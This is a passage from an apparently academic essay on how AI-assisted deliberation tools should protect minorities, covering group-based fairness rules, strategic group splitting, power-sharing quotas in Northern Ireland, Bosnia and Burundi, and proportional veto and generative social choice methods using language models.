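Here $n_g$, $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the size, average and variance of group $g$, and $n$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the same figures for the whole population. Suppose two people in a richer class live to 50 and 90, and two in a poorer class live to 48 and 88. The classes differ by 2 years on average, and the total variance is 401. A generation later, the lifespans are 65 and 85 in the richer class and 55 and 75 in the poorer one. The average gap between the classes has grown to 10 years, but the total variance has fallen to 125.

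By the same formula, all the variance in approval under S1 lies between groups, because everybody in a group gives the same score. Under S2, about 95% of the variance lies inside group A, between the five dissenters and the rest. An organiser who compared only the averages of A, B and C would see all the inequality that S1 causes but miss almost all the inequality that S2 causes.

Murray and colleagues reply that researchers who measure inequality only by education can't detect inequality that is unrelated to education. They deny that they want to ignore social causes. They plan to measure how health varies across individuals first, and then use income, education and occupation to explain the variation.

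Braveman and colleagues think this plan gives researchers too little direction. After measuring how unequal people's health is, researchers still have to ask what distinguishes healthy people from unhealthy ones, and past evidence already points to social position. Comparing people by education doesn't imply that education is the cause, or prevent researchers from studying variation among people with the same education. Braveman and colleagues also distinguish a doctor's duty to care equally about every patient's suffering from a public authority's duty to consider that some groups persistently bear more illness and have fewer resources to deal with it.

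The World Health Organization (WHO)'s 1995–1998 initiative on health equity compared groups, while some WHO researchers from 1998 to 2003 emphasised individuals, according to the *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*. The WHO recommends reporting health indicators by group to monitor inequity, according to *Inequalities in health*.

Organisers of a deliberation can likewise publish both group averages and the spread of individual scores, but they still have to choose a statement when the two measures favour different ones. Eyal's draft cites the argument that policymakers can get data about groups more easily than data about individuals. This practical argument for using groups is weaker in a deliberation, because a system that predicts approval already has a score for each participant.

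### Disliking a text and being badly off

Suppose the 100 participants are discussing housing. S1 calls for a cap on rents, S2 proposes a weaker limit, and the ten members of C are landlords. Their average approval of S1 is 0.3, which makes them the least satisfied group, so the worst-off-group rule selects S2 over S1. Young's argument does not support this choice, because the landlords' low approval does not show that society's institutions restrict their lives. Conversely, tenants who have never expected much from a landlord may approve of a text that offers them very little.

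To apply Rawls's test, an organiser would ask how each proposal would affect the incomes and opportunities of the least advantaged. Answering this requires evidence about rents and wages, which approval scores don't contain.

The argument from social structure therefore supports protecting some demographic groups more strongly than protecting opinion groups. Gender, race and class shape people's prospects before a deliberation starts and after it ends. An opinion group found by Polis is closer to what Young calls an aggregate, a set of people whom outsiders group by some attribute, as insurers group smokers. Its members may have no connection beyond similar votes. Because their votes on the statements help define the group, membership can't explain their low approval of those statements the way gender helps explain low pay.

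An opinion group can still overlap with a structural one. If most members of a group opposed to Uber were taxi drivers at risk of losing their income, the drivers might have a structural claim. But that claim would rest on their position in the labour market, and would apply equally to a driver the software had placed in the other group.

Even for demographic groups, the argument doesn't support the worst-off-group rule as organisers have used it. The 19 segments in the guidelines project protected men as much as women, and protected every level of education equally, which an argument about disadvantage doesn't justify. The argument also doesn't justify measuring a group's interests by its average approval, since Young stresses that members of a social group usually disagree widely about politics. Young instead proposes that the public hear what people in different social positions have experienced,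 which can reveal effects of a policy that others had missed.

### Speaking for everyone

A better reason to protect opinion groups is that a consensus statement is presented as the view of all participants. If the landlords reject S1, publishing it in their name misrepresents them, however rich they are. This complaint can count under Scanlon's theory because the theory allows objections unrelated to a person's well-being.

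But each misrepresented person has the same complaint. The five dissenters can object to S2 as strongly as the ten landlords can object to S1, and so could a single dissenter. This reasoning points towards the worst-off-participant rule, or even towards requiring everyone's consent. To justify a rule about groups, organisers have to make a more modest claim, such as "people on every side support this text". High approval in each opinion group is good evidence for this claim, provided the groups match the sides of the dispute. The Israeli-Palestinian statements made this kind of claim.

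Organisers could also publish the number of people who reject the text. A note that five of the 100 participants oppose S2 would largely answer the complaint that the statement misrepresents them. It would not help anyone the policy itself would harm.

Another possible reason is that an agreement between hostile sides may fail unless each side cooperates. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes contractarianism, which derives moral rules from bargains that serve each party's own interests, from Scanlon's contractualism, which starts from people's equal moral status. This practical argument is closer to contractarianism. It would give a strong claim to protection to a landlords' association that could obstruct a rent policy, but none to the five dissenters, who could obstruct nothing.

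## The risk of fixing categories in place

A rule that protects groups may give people a reason to keep dividing themselves into those groups. The worry runs as follows:

1. Organisers choose the categories that divide the participants.
2. The rule protects the groups that organisers recognise, and no others.
3. People therefore gain by presenting themselves as a recognised group.
4. Organisers publish results that describe the public in terms of those groups.
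5. The next deliberation, or the next model that developers train on the data, reuses the same categories.

If all five steps hold, a division that organisers picked for convenience gets harder to abandon with every round. It could become fixed in official records and rules, in how people see themselves, or both.

Everyone who uses the worst-off-group rule takes the first step. The five dissenters in group A illustrate the second, since the rule protected them only when organisers counted them as a group. The last three steps are predictions about how people behave. The closest evidence, from countries that divide political power among ethnic groups, is only an analogy. A candidate for office has much more to gain from a label than someone voting on a statement, and many of these countries adopted their systems after conflicts that had already made the labels important.

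### An incentive in the scores

Suppose two equally large groups vote on statements S and T. The first group approves S at a rate of 0.9 and T at 0.5. The second approves S at 0.4 and T at 0.7. The table shows what happens when organisers split a group into two halves with identical views.

| Groups | Product for S | Product for T | Product selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 0.360 | 0.350 | S | T |
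| Second group halved | 0.144 | 0.245 | T | T |
| Both groups halved | 0.130 | 0.123 | S | T |

If the second group is split in half, its views count twice in the product and its preferred statement wins, even though nobody changes a vote. If the first group is also split, S wins again, so each side has a reason to split whenever the other might.

A simple average of the groups' rates has the same weakness. S leads T by 0.65 to 0.60 with the original groups, but T leads by 0.63 to 0.57 after the second group splits. Because every group has equal weight, whatever its size, a group can gain influence by splitting. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, a help page for an online tool that groups participants by opinion, presents equal weight as a way for smaller groups to be heard.

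A designer can remove the incentive by raising each group's rate to the power of its share of the participants before multiplying. A group split into two halves with the same rate then has the same effect as the whole group. But small groups lose their extra weight. If the second group had a fifth of the participants, S would beat T by 0.77 to 0.53, although most of that group rejects S.

The minimum selects T throughout, because copying a group can't change which rate is lowest. But under the minimum, the people who object most can gain by splitting from a more contented group, as the five dissenters would by leaving A.

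Such tactics would be hard to use on Polis, where software forms the groups from votes. A faction's members would have to vote differently from one another on enough other statements to form two clusters, and they can't control how the software groups everyone else. When organisers fix the groups in advance, a faction only needs to persuade them to list it separately.

### Changing category to gain from it

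Northern Ireland is a clear example of the third step. Under the 1998 peace agreement, each member of its Assembly registers as a unionist, a nationalist or "other". Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want a united Ireland. Stojanović (2018) explains in *Political marginalization of "Others" in consociational regimes* that the First Minister and Deputy First Minister originally needed the support of a majority of unionist members, a majority of nationalist members and a majority of the whole Assembly.

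In November 2001, over 70% of members supported David Trimble and Mark Durkan for First Minister and deputy First Minister, but the pair still could not be elected, according to the Alliance Party's *Tough Decisions Leave Alliance with a Role*. Three members of Alliance, which was neither unionist nor nationalist, re-registered as unionists. Trimble then won with every nationalist vote and 51% of the unionist vote, according to the Irish Examiner's *Trimble re-elected as First Minister*. The record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) for 6 November lists the members' redesignation letters alongside the election.

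Alliance was open about the tactic. It called the voting system "highly flawed" and planned to switch back after about a week. In an earlier debate in the Northern Ireland Assembly, an opponent of such switches had proposed a higher threshold to deter members from "falsely claiming that they are Unionist or Nationalist". In 2006, an agreement stopped members from changing their designation during a term unless they changed party. The categories therefore became more rigid after members had shown how easily they could move between them.

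Candidates in Burundi have a stronger incentive to stand as members of another group. Tutsi make up about 14% of the population, but the constitution reserves 40% of the seats in the National Assembly for them. Stojanović, citing a Burundian correspondent, reports that some Hutu and occasionally Twa candidates have stood as Tutsi. Most people knew, but the authorities had no legal way to stop these candidates.

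Both cases support the claim that people adopt a label when it brings power, but neither shows that anyone's identity changed. The Alliance members openly said that the label they took did not fit them.

### Bosnia's three peoples

Bosnia and Herzegovina is more relevant to the fifth step. The 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended the war there, included a constitution that recognises Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". Each has one of the three seats in the Presidency and five of the 15 seats in the House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament. People who don't declare an affiliation with any of these groups can't stand for either body.

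Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the Court accepted that the rules had aimed to restore peace, but found that keeping them was disproportionate. Power-sharing did not have to exclude everyone else. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, had suggested that the Presidency include at most one member from each people and at most one from the "others". This would have prevented one people from dominating without reserving every seat.

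The judgment did not require Bosnia to give up power-sharing or ignore ethnicity. The Court noted that states may treat groups differently to correct factual inequalities between them, and that failing to do so can be discriminatory.

Later cases have had mixed results. In 2014, the Court ruled for Azra Zornić, who described herself simply as a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In a case brought by a voter, *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023), a chamber of the Court held that nobody should have to vote only along prescribed ethnic lines. But the Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible on 25 June 2025 (Strasbourg Observers, 2025), holding that the voter lacked victim status and had misused his application. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes uncertainty about whether people can still challenge the election rules for the House of Peoples.

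Candidates can still win such cases. In *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the Court found discrimination against a member of parliament who declared no affiliation with the three peoples. Two colleagues had nominated him to be chair or deputy chair of the first chamber, but his nomination never went to a vote.

The mediators at Dayton expected the rules to conflict with human rights. They added a clause that gave the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, so that Bosnia could phase the rules out. Three decades later, parliament has not amended the rules, and the constitutional court has not struck them down.

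Old population figures have also stayed in use. *Democratic Front v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) describes a rule in the Federation, one of the country's two main parts, that officials must use the prewar 1991 census for calculations that need demographic data. In 2022, the international official who oversees the peace agreement imposed an exception for seats in the Federation's own House of Peoples. The old census had a purpose, though, because counting only the people who remained after ethnic cleansing could have rewarded those who carried it out. The election law tied the use of that census to the full implementation of the peace agreement's annex on refugees and displaced persons.

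### Do quotas harden identities?

Categories can persist in law without gaining a stronger hold on people. On this second question, the evidence points both ways.

In *Power-Sharing, Ethnic Agnosticism, and Political Pragmatism* (1993), Lijphart, a leading advocate of power-sharing, distinguished systems that fix the groups in advance from systems that let groups form themselves, for instance by winning seats under proportional representation. He preferred self-formed groups because ethnic loyalties can change. He judged that Malaysia's flexible coalition of ethnic parties had worked much better than the rigid systems of Lebanon and Cyprus. But the three countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fixed groups.

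In a 2005 opinion that the Court quotes in *Begić*, the Venice Commission warned that Bosnia's rules forced some people to "artificially identify" with one of the three peoples. It also warned that politicians would judge every issue by whether it benefited their own people. In the 2013 census, only 3.7% of Bosnians belonged to none of the three peoples. That figure is weak evidence that the constitution hardened identities, because a war had already been fought along the same lines.

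Evidence from Northern Ireland suggests the opposite. By 2014, after 16 years of official designations, 40% of survey respondents called themselves neither unionist nor nationalist, compared with 32% who chose unionist and 25% who chose nationalist. "Neither" had been the most common answer since 2006, and it was even more common among younger people. Yet only 11 of the 90 Assembly members elected in 2017 registered as "other". The Assembly's voting rules may explain a little of the gap, since they give unionist and nationalist members more influence over key decisions. McGarry and O'Leary, whom Stojanović cites, call this a minor incentive for voters. People who choose "neither" in a survey may also vote less often, or vote for a unionist or nationalist party for other reasons.

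The survey shows that official categories can remain in force while many people stop identifying with them, but it can't show whether people would have stopped faster without those categories.

People may reject categories because they are imposed. In 1993, Lijphart thought this was probably why ethnic differences seemed muted in South Africa, where the white minority government had long enforced racial and ethnic divisions. If so, those differences would re-emerge under democracy, and he predicted that ethnicity would be a stronger political force by about 2005.

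How a quota is designed may matter as much as whether it exists. Horowitz (2014) describes two approaches to severely divided societies. One guarantees the main groups a place in government, while the other rewards moderates who compromise across group lines. Proponents of both expect ethnic parties to represent the groups. Burundi combines the two approaches by limiting each ethnic group to two of any three candidates registered together on a party's list. Hutu parties therefore typically put a Tutsi candidate second or third, and Tutsi parties put a Hutu candidate in one of those places. The quota keeps the ethnic labels but gives each party a reason to recruit from the other group.

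### Published results

Organisers of a deliberation can affect how people see a division when they report results by group. A reader could take the 72% Republican support for the vaccine guidelines as evidence of a partisan divide, or as evidence that most Republicans agreed with everyone else. The organisers of the Israeli-Palestinian dialogue withheld each side's figures because publishing them might deepen divisions.

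The power-sharing cases provide little evidence about the effect of publication alone, because citizens of those countries encounter the categories in elections, schools and the news. A direct test would show randomly chosen participants their opinion group, hide it from the others, and compare how the two sets later vote and describe their opponents.

### The debate in machine learning

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have had a similar argument about race. In *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), Benthall and Haynes describe a vicious cycle in the United States. Institutions assign people to racial categories and then separate them in housing, schools and jobs. The separated groups have unequal opportunities, and the unequal results make the categories seem natural. A system designer who uses racial labels, even to make outcomes fairer, helps keep the categories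 in use, but one who ignores race will reproduce the inequality without measuring it.

As a solution, Benthall and Haynes propose letting an algorithm find segregated groups. For each area, it would add up data on residents' appearance, class and national origin. Principal component analysis, which Polis also uses, would then place people on a scale, and a cut-off would divide them into groups. The groups would change as segregation patterns changed. They had not built or tested such a system, and they acknowledge that its groups might not match the racial categories people recognise.

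Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, share the concern about fixed categories but call it "a grave error" to replace race with inferred categories. People and institutions still treat people differently by race, so a measure that leaves race out could miss the discrimination it was meant to detect. People may also interpret the new groups as races, as some customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results.

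This objection applies to opinion groups as well. Polis forms new groups in each conversation, so it doesn't commit organisers to a lasting list of categories. But if members of one religion disliked the winning statement ten conversations in a row, the software might group them with different people each time, and nobody would see the pattern.

Categories can reveal disparities, as in the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS did not take race as an input, but journalists found that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. They could make this comparison only because a sheriff's office in Florida had recorded each defendant's race.

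The same case illustrates careless reuse of labels. Hanna and colleagues report that one of the journalists did not know how the office had classified people. The office may have asked them, copied other records or let officers judge by appearance. Researchers then based much of the field's debate on these labels.

Categories can also mislead when a system uses them to guess what a person wants. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that fitting a model to a group's views risks stereotyping its members as alike. Using questionnaire results from 152 people, they tested models on requests for advice that involved conflicting values. The advice better reflected a person's values when the model received up to two values that were relevant to the request and important to that person than when it received the person's age, gender,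 political affiliation and ethnicity.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers judged the advice against the same questionnaire that supplied the values. It also doesn't rule out using traits only to check outcomes afterwards. Such a check is less likely than a selection rule to entrench a category, because it gives no group more say in the outcome. It supports the comparisons between groups that Young defends, while keeping the categories out of the decision.

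### Ways to keep categories open

*Regrouping for each question* interrupts the fifth step. It suits a stand-alone consultation that aims to find a statement both sides of one dispute accept. An organiser who runs many consultations also needs some fixed categories to check whether the same people keep losing.

Self-chosen membership avoids assigning people to groups they reject, but also lets them switch groups more easily to gain an advantage. South Tyrol, an Italian province that divides public jobs among German, Italian and Ladin speakers, has tried to limit such switching. Until 2005, residents declared their group in the census, the declaration bound them for ten years, and anyone who refused could not stand for office. Now the census is anonymous, and only people who want to use the quotas make a personal declaration. A declaration takes effect after 18 months. People can change it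 after five years, but the change takes effect two years later.

Organisers of a deliberation that lasts an afternoon can't impose such delays, but they can ask people to choose a group before seeing the candidate statements. They also have to decide who may form a new group. If anyone can, a single objector can register as a group of one, and the worst-off-group rule becomes the worst-off-participant rule for that person. If organisers set a minimum size, they are again deciding who gets protection.

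Once a self-chosen group label carries power, other members of the group may dispute a person's claim to it. In 2016, Bosnia's constitutional court objected to a rule that in effect let members of one people choose another people's delegate. It held that delegates must be "legitimate representatives" of the people whose seats they hold.

In later work that Stojanović discusses, Lijphart found only one real drawback in letting groups form themselves: it rules out giving minorities more than their proportional share of seats. This drawback matters here because the worst-off-group rule deliberately gives small groups extra influence. *Minority Over-representation through Seat-cap Imposition and Regressive Representation* proposes electoral systems that would give minorities extra seats without naming them in advance, for example by capping the number of seats any party can win.

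Overlapping groups make it harder to treat any one trait as a person's whole identity. In the Remesh guidelines project, which had 19 overlapping segments, a Republican woman, for instance, contributed to the results for both Republicans and women, but the organisers still chose the list of traits.

*Expiry dates* work only if someone has to act to keep the categories. Lebanon's constitution describes the religious quotas in parliament as provisional, but they last until parliament passes an election law without them. Members who won their seats under the quotas would have to vote to end them. In 2009, the president proposed a commission on abolishing the system, and most politicians resisted the idea or were sceptical of it. Bosnia's phase-out clause also set no date.

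Organisers of a deliberation can reverse that default more easily because no seats are at stake. After each round, they could drop every category from the selection rule unless they have a new reason to keep it, while still recording the important ones to monitor results. Benthall and Haynes suggest that each racial label should also carry a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. A similar note on "Republican" could show a later team that a participant ticked that box in 2023, so the team could ask again.

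## Rules that protect minorities without naming groups

Organisers still have to choose categories, even if they drop or renew them after each round. Several newer rules avoid that choice. The proportional veto core lets any set of participants block statements in proportion to its size. Mean-split scores test each statement against every division that the votes reveal. Generative social choice offers large enough coalitions their own statements instead of producing a single text.

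### Blocking by coalitions of any kind

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto core in 1981. A coalition is any set of participants, whether or not anyone has named it as a group. When $n$ participants choose between $m$ statements, a coalition $T$ blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set $S$ of other statements to it and

$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The core contains every statement that no coalition blocks.

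Suppose 100 participants are choosing between ten statements. A coalition of 30 can rule out a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the statements to it. That means at least eight, so the coalition can rule out the two statements that all its members like least. With one more member, it could rule out three. When there are many statements, rounding makes little difference, and 30% of the participants can rule out roughly the worst 30% of statements if they agree on which those are.

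People who dislike a statement for opposite reasons may share no set of alternatives, and then they can't block it together. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows why a rule can't drop the requirement that they agree on alternatives. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, a rule that let them combine their objections without this agreement would eliminate all three.

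Moulin proved that his proportional veto core is never empty. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, illustrate the choice between majority and minority with 60 people who rank three options a, b, c and 40 who rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects option a. The core contains only option b, because it excludes any option that more than a third of the voters rank last, and 40 voters rank a last while 60 rank c last. They suggest that option a might suit a presidential election, but would be unlikely to stop the violence if the options were settlements of an armed dispute.

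In the example of 100 participants, the core contains S1 and S2 but not S3, because 85 people like S3 least. The ten members of C like S1 least, but they are too few to block it, since blocking one statement out of three takes at least 34 people. To pick one winner, Ianovski and Kondratev use veto by consumption, which starts every statement with equal credit. All participants use up credit at the same rate, each from their least favourite remaining statement, and the last statement with credit wins. This method selects S1, so C does no better than under the utilitarian rule.

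C's weakness comes partly from the short list of candidates. The table shows how many statements a united coalition can rule out.

| Coalition among 100 participants | 3 statements | 16 statements | 101 statements | 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 people | 0 | 0 | 5 | 49 |
| 10 people | 0 | 1 | 10 | 99 |
| 30 people | 0 | 4 | 30 | 299 |
| 60 people | 1 | 9 | 60 | 599 |

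A lone dissenter could rule out three of 16 drafts in a group of five, the usual size in the Habermas Machine's trials, but none in a group of 100.

The core can also leave much undecided. Ianovski and Kondratev found that, with randomly generated rankings of 100 candidates by 100 voters, it contained 73% of the candidates on average. Some statements in the core may also serve the population badly. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, uses a model in which people and statements have positions, and a statement serves a person worse the farther it is from them. In the worst case, with $m$ drafts, the total distance from people to a statement in the core is $2m-1$ times the lowest possible total, or 31 times with 16 drafts. The best rules that use only rankings guarantee a total of at most 3 times the lowest possible. One of them weights each statement by its first-place votes instead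 of equally, but this moves power towards the majority. In the 100-participant example, it would leave only S1.

### Extending the veto to unlimited statements

A language model can write endless drafts, so a share "of the statements" needs a new meaning. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as the output of a model given a fixed prompt. If $\mu(S)$ is the probability that a random draft falls in the set $S$, coalition $T$ blocks a statement when all its members prefer everything in $S$ to it and

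$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\epsilon.$$

The allowance $\epsilon$ makes blocking harder. A statement's critical $\epsilon$ is the smallest allowance at which no coalition blocks it, so a low value means the statement comes close to satisfying every coalition's claim.

The algorithm for finding such a statement is short:

1. Draw a large number of statements from $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Pick a participant at random and remove the statement that this person likes least among those left.
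3. Repeat the second step until one statement remains.

The procedure works because nobody removes a statement they prefer to the eventual winner. If a coalition could block the winner within the sample, its members would have used all their turns to remove statements outside the set they prefer to the winner. But that set would be so large that the coalition would have more turns than there are statements outside it, so the winner would have been removed too.

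The number of statements and questions needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the size of the population. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and a 95% chance of success, this means about 10,800 statements and as many questions. Thirty drafts would contain a suitable statement with 95% probability, but identifying it is harder. In the hardest cases, it's like telling which side of a slightly biased coin comes up more often, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than $1/\epsilon^2$.

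People can't easily name their least favourite out of thousands of texts. They could compare two at a time, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ the simplest version would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, and its errors could weaken the guarantee.

The allowance also excludes small minorities. A coalition whose share of the participants is $\epsilon$ or less can't block anything, so at $\epsilon=0.1$ the ten members of C have no protection. Protecting the five dissenters in A would take an $\epsilon$ below 0.05, which requires more than about 48,000 drafts. Even with no allowance, a lone dissenter among 100 can block only statements they rank in the worst 1% of the distribution.

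### Testing voting rules and language models

Chooi and colleagues tested much smaller samples. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote 100 statements and ranked them on behalf of 100 invented people with detailed profiles. Each voting rule was applied to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical $\epsilon$ using all 100 people and all 100 statements. They also had a GPT model write a new common-ground statement, giving it varying amounts of information. The table gives average critical $\epsilon$, where lower is better.

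| Method | Healthcare | Abortion | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.0005 | 0.0075 | – |
| Schulze method | 0.0030 | 0.0108 | – |
| Instant runoff | 0.0063 | 0.0203 | – |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0158 | 0.0865 | – |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.0080 | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given the 20 statements | 0.0090 | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
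| GPT, also given the rankings | 0.0038 | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, given the topic and the 20 voters' profiles | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0082 | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Veto by consumption should do best in this comparison because it is designed to find a statement in the core. It did surprisingly well even with only a fifth of the voters and statements. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because a statement can be ranked first by the most people while many others rank it near the bottom.

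The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, scored about ten times worse than veto by consumption. The absolute gap is small, since a critical $\epsilon$ of 0.0108 corresponds to about one voter in 100. The main objection to Schulze is therefore what it permits in bad cases, rather than its average performance here.

The language models did well with a mixed population but badly with conservative voters on abortion. GPT wrote statements that did worse than one picked at random from the conservatives' own statements when it was given only the topic. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers train such models to suit the general population. Providing voter profiles helped, but a model's estimate of common ground is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned. No real participants ranked the statements in any of these tests, although the voting rules came out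 in the same order on data from real elections.

### Who decides what counts as 70% of the alternatives

Chooi and colleagues' example of 99 neutral statements and one insult shows how the model's distribution over statements affects how large a coalition must be to block one. If the model writes the insult 1% of the time, any coalition of more than 1% of the participants that prefers the neutral statements can block it. The 49 people it insults are far more than 1%, so they can block it even though the other 51 prefer it.

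The same arithmetic can work against the minority. Suppose a badly chosen prompt makes the model write interchangeable insults more than 49% of the time. Although nobody's preferences have changed, the 51 who prefer the insults now have a large enough set to block every neutral statement, and the 49 can no longer block the insults.

Chooi and colleagues suggest picking a random participant and having the model write from that person's perspective, as they do in their experiments. This gives each participant equal influence over the distribution, but it wouldn't help here if all 51 would write insults. They also suggest using a base model, which lacks the later training that seems to push language models away from the political centre.

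Treating all possible statements equally isn't neutral either. In another example from Chooi and colleagues, the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Ninety-nine voters like only 0 and one likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives those two points a probability of zero, so the participants could veto both and end up with a number nobody wants. To fix this, Chooi and colleagues weight each alternative by the total utility voters get from it. Then 0 gets 99% of the weight and is the only alternative in the core. The lone voter gets nothing, and the designer again needs approval scores that are comparable between people, which rankings had made unnecessary.

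### Averaging over every split

Polis collects approvals, not rankings, and converting approvals into rankings can produce bad outcomes. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong imagine three voters who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}. If each voter's ranking places a above the other option they disapprove of, the veto core contains only a, which nobody approves. Their own rule gives more veto power to people who approve more options. Blair and colleagues object that this wouldn't suit a platform where every statement could also appear in negated form, because each consistent voter would then approve exactly half of the statements.

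Blair and colleagues keep the idea of comparing groups but use many partitions. Every statement $y$ divides the participants into those who approve it and those who don't. They score statement $x$ on each of these splits and take the average:

$$B(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} b\big(a_1,a_2;w\big).$$

For each $y$, $w$ is the share of participants who approve $y$, $a_1$ is the approval rate of $x$ among them, and $a_2$ is its approval rate among the rest. Two formulas for $b$ stand out:

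$$b_{\text{PD}}=4\,(w a_1)\,\big((1-w)a_2\big),\qquad b_p=\big(w a_1^{\,p}+(1-w)a_2^{\,p}\big)^{1/p}\quad(p\le 1).$$

The first, *pairwise disagreement*, counts pairs of people who both approve $x$ but disagree about $y$. Its average over all the splits is higher for statements whose approvers often disagree about other things. The second, the *p-mean*, equals overall approval at $p=1$ and approaches the lower of the two rates as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. In that limit, it equals the worst-off-group rule's score for each split.

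In an example from Blair and colleagues, four of six people approve $x$, two approve $y$, and one approves both. The approval rate of $x$ is therefore 1/2 among $y$'s supporters and 3/4 among the others. For this split, pairwise disagreement is $4\times\frac16\times\frac36=\frac13$, and the minimum approval rate is 1/2.

The case for these formulas rests on axioms, conditions that a good score should meet. An average over splits is the only kind of score for which all of the following hold:

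- Merging two lists of statements gives the average of their scores, weighted by length.
- It doesn't matter which participant cast which votes.
- Copying every participant the same number of times changes nothing.

Some further conditions determine pairwise disagreement up to a constant. The measure must rank statements as Polis does when the groups are fixed, and if both groups have the same approval rate, halving that rate must quarter the score. It must also ignore how disapprovers are split between the groups. In the earlier example with 30 approvers in each of two groups, the score therefore stays at 0.36 when the group sizes change from 70 and 30 to 50 and 50.

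For the p-mean, halving both approval rates must halve the score. With a fixed number of approvers, the score must be highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The last, more technical condition is that the score must come from adding the two groups' transformed rates, weighted by size.

The choice of formula matters a great deal to a small minority. Suppose 95 of 100 participants approve statement $x$ and the other five reject it, while those five and 76 others approve a rival statement $z$. The participants also vote on 100 other statements. On 20 of these, the five vote one way and everyone else votes the other way. On the remaining 80, the participants split into the same two halves of 50 each time. All five are in one half, and $z$'s other supporters are divided evenly between the two.

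| | Average minimum | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, which the five reject | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $z$, which the five approve | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The minimum favours $z$, the statement the five accept, even though no one has identified them as a group. Pairwise disagreement favours $x$, because a split of 5 against 95 can contribute at most $4\times0.05\times0.95=0.19$. Pairwise disagreement would favour $z$ only if the five differed from the other 95 on at least about 62% of the statements, compared with 11% for the minimum.

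So a minority's protection depends on how many statements reveal its disagreement with everyone else. A lone dissenter whose view appears in only one statement has almost no protection. This also makes manipulation possible, since submitting ten rewordings of a statement gets the same split counted ten times. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that off-topic comments and platitudes create irrelevant splits, and suggest that moderators or a language model could reduce their weight.

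They also note that the scores ignore the content of statements, so the scores can't distinguish an ideological dispute from strategic voting. Because the scores are computed from pairs of statements, they also can't distinguish a population with two hostile camps from one with many different opinions.

In the French election tests, missing votes changed these scores much less than they changed Polis's, but the mathematical guarantee is far weaker. With 100 statements, a 15% chance of seeing each vote, and approval rates between 15% and 85%, the published bound for pairwise disagreement guarantees an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence only if there are at least about two billion participants.

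The scores selected different statements in a real Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage. The average minimum selected one saying that no business should pay less than a living wage (63% approval). Polis's score selected one expressing worry that customers would spend less as prices rose (59%), and pairwise disagreement selected one calling the policy a good if imperfect start on income inequality (72%). Only about 16% of the possible votes were observed, so we can't tell which of these statements had the broadest support.

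### A short list instead of a single text

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that removes much of the conflict by allowing several statements. The process returns $k$ statements and assigns each to an equal share of the $n$ participants. It looks for the statement and group of $n/k$ people that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible, then removes those people and repeats the search among the rest.

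Each round therefore applies the worst-off-participant rule to a coalition that the process picks because its members agree. With $k=1$, the coalition includes everyone, and the process returns S3 in the 100-participant example. With $k=5$ and the same three candidates, it assigns S1 to all 60 members of A, in three blocs of 20, and S2 to everyone in B and C. Every participant gets their favourite, and the lowest approval is 0.6.

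The process guarantees *balanced justified representation* for $n$ people and a list of $k$ statements. If at least $n/k$ people all rate some possible statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate at that level or higher. So if 60 of 100 people rate a statement at that level or higher and the list has five places, at most 19 of them can be assigned one they rate lower. In this example, the guarantee does not cover groups of fewer than 20.

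The guarantee assumes that a language model predicts ratings perfectly and always writes the best possible statement. In tests by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The guarantee also requires the model to consider enough people at once. With 100 participants and five statements, no process can give the guarantee if the model writes for at most 16 people at a time.

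The results with real people were still good. Fish and colleagues collected opinions on abortion from 100 US residents, produced five statements, and showed them to a new sample of 100. Of these, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". But the five statements can contradict one another, so they describe the public's views without giving the public a common position.

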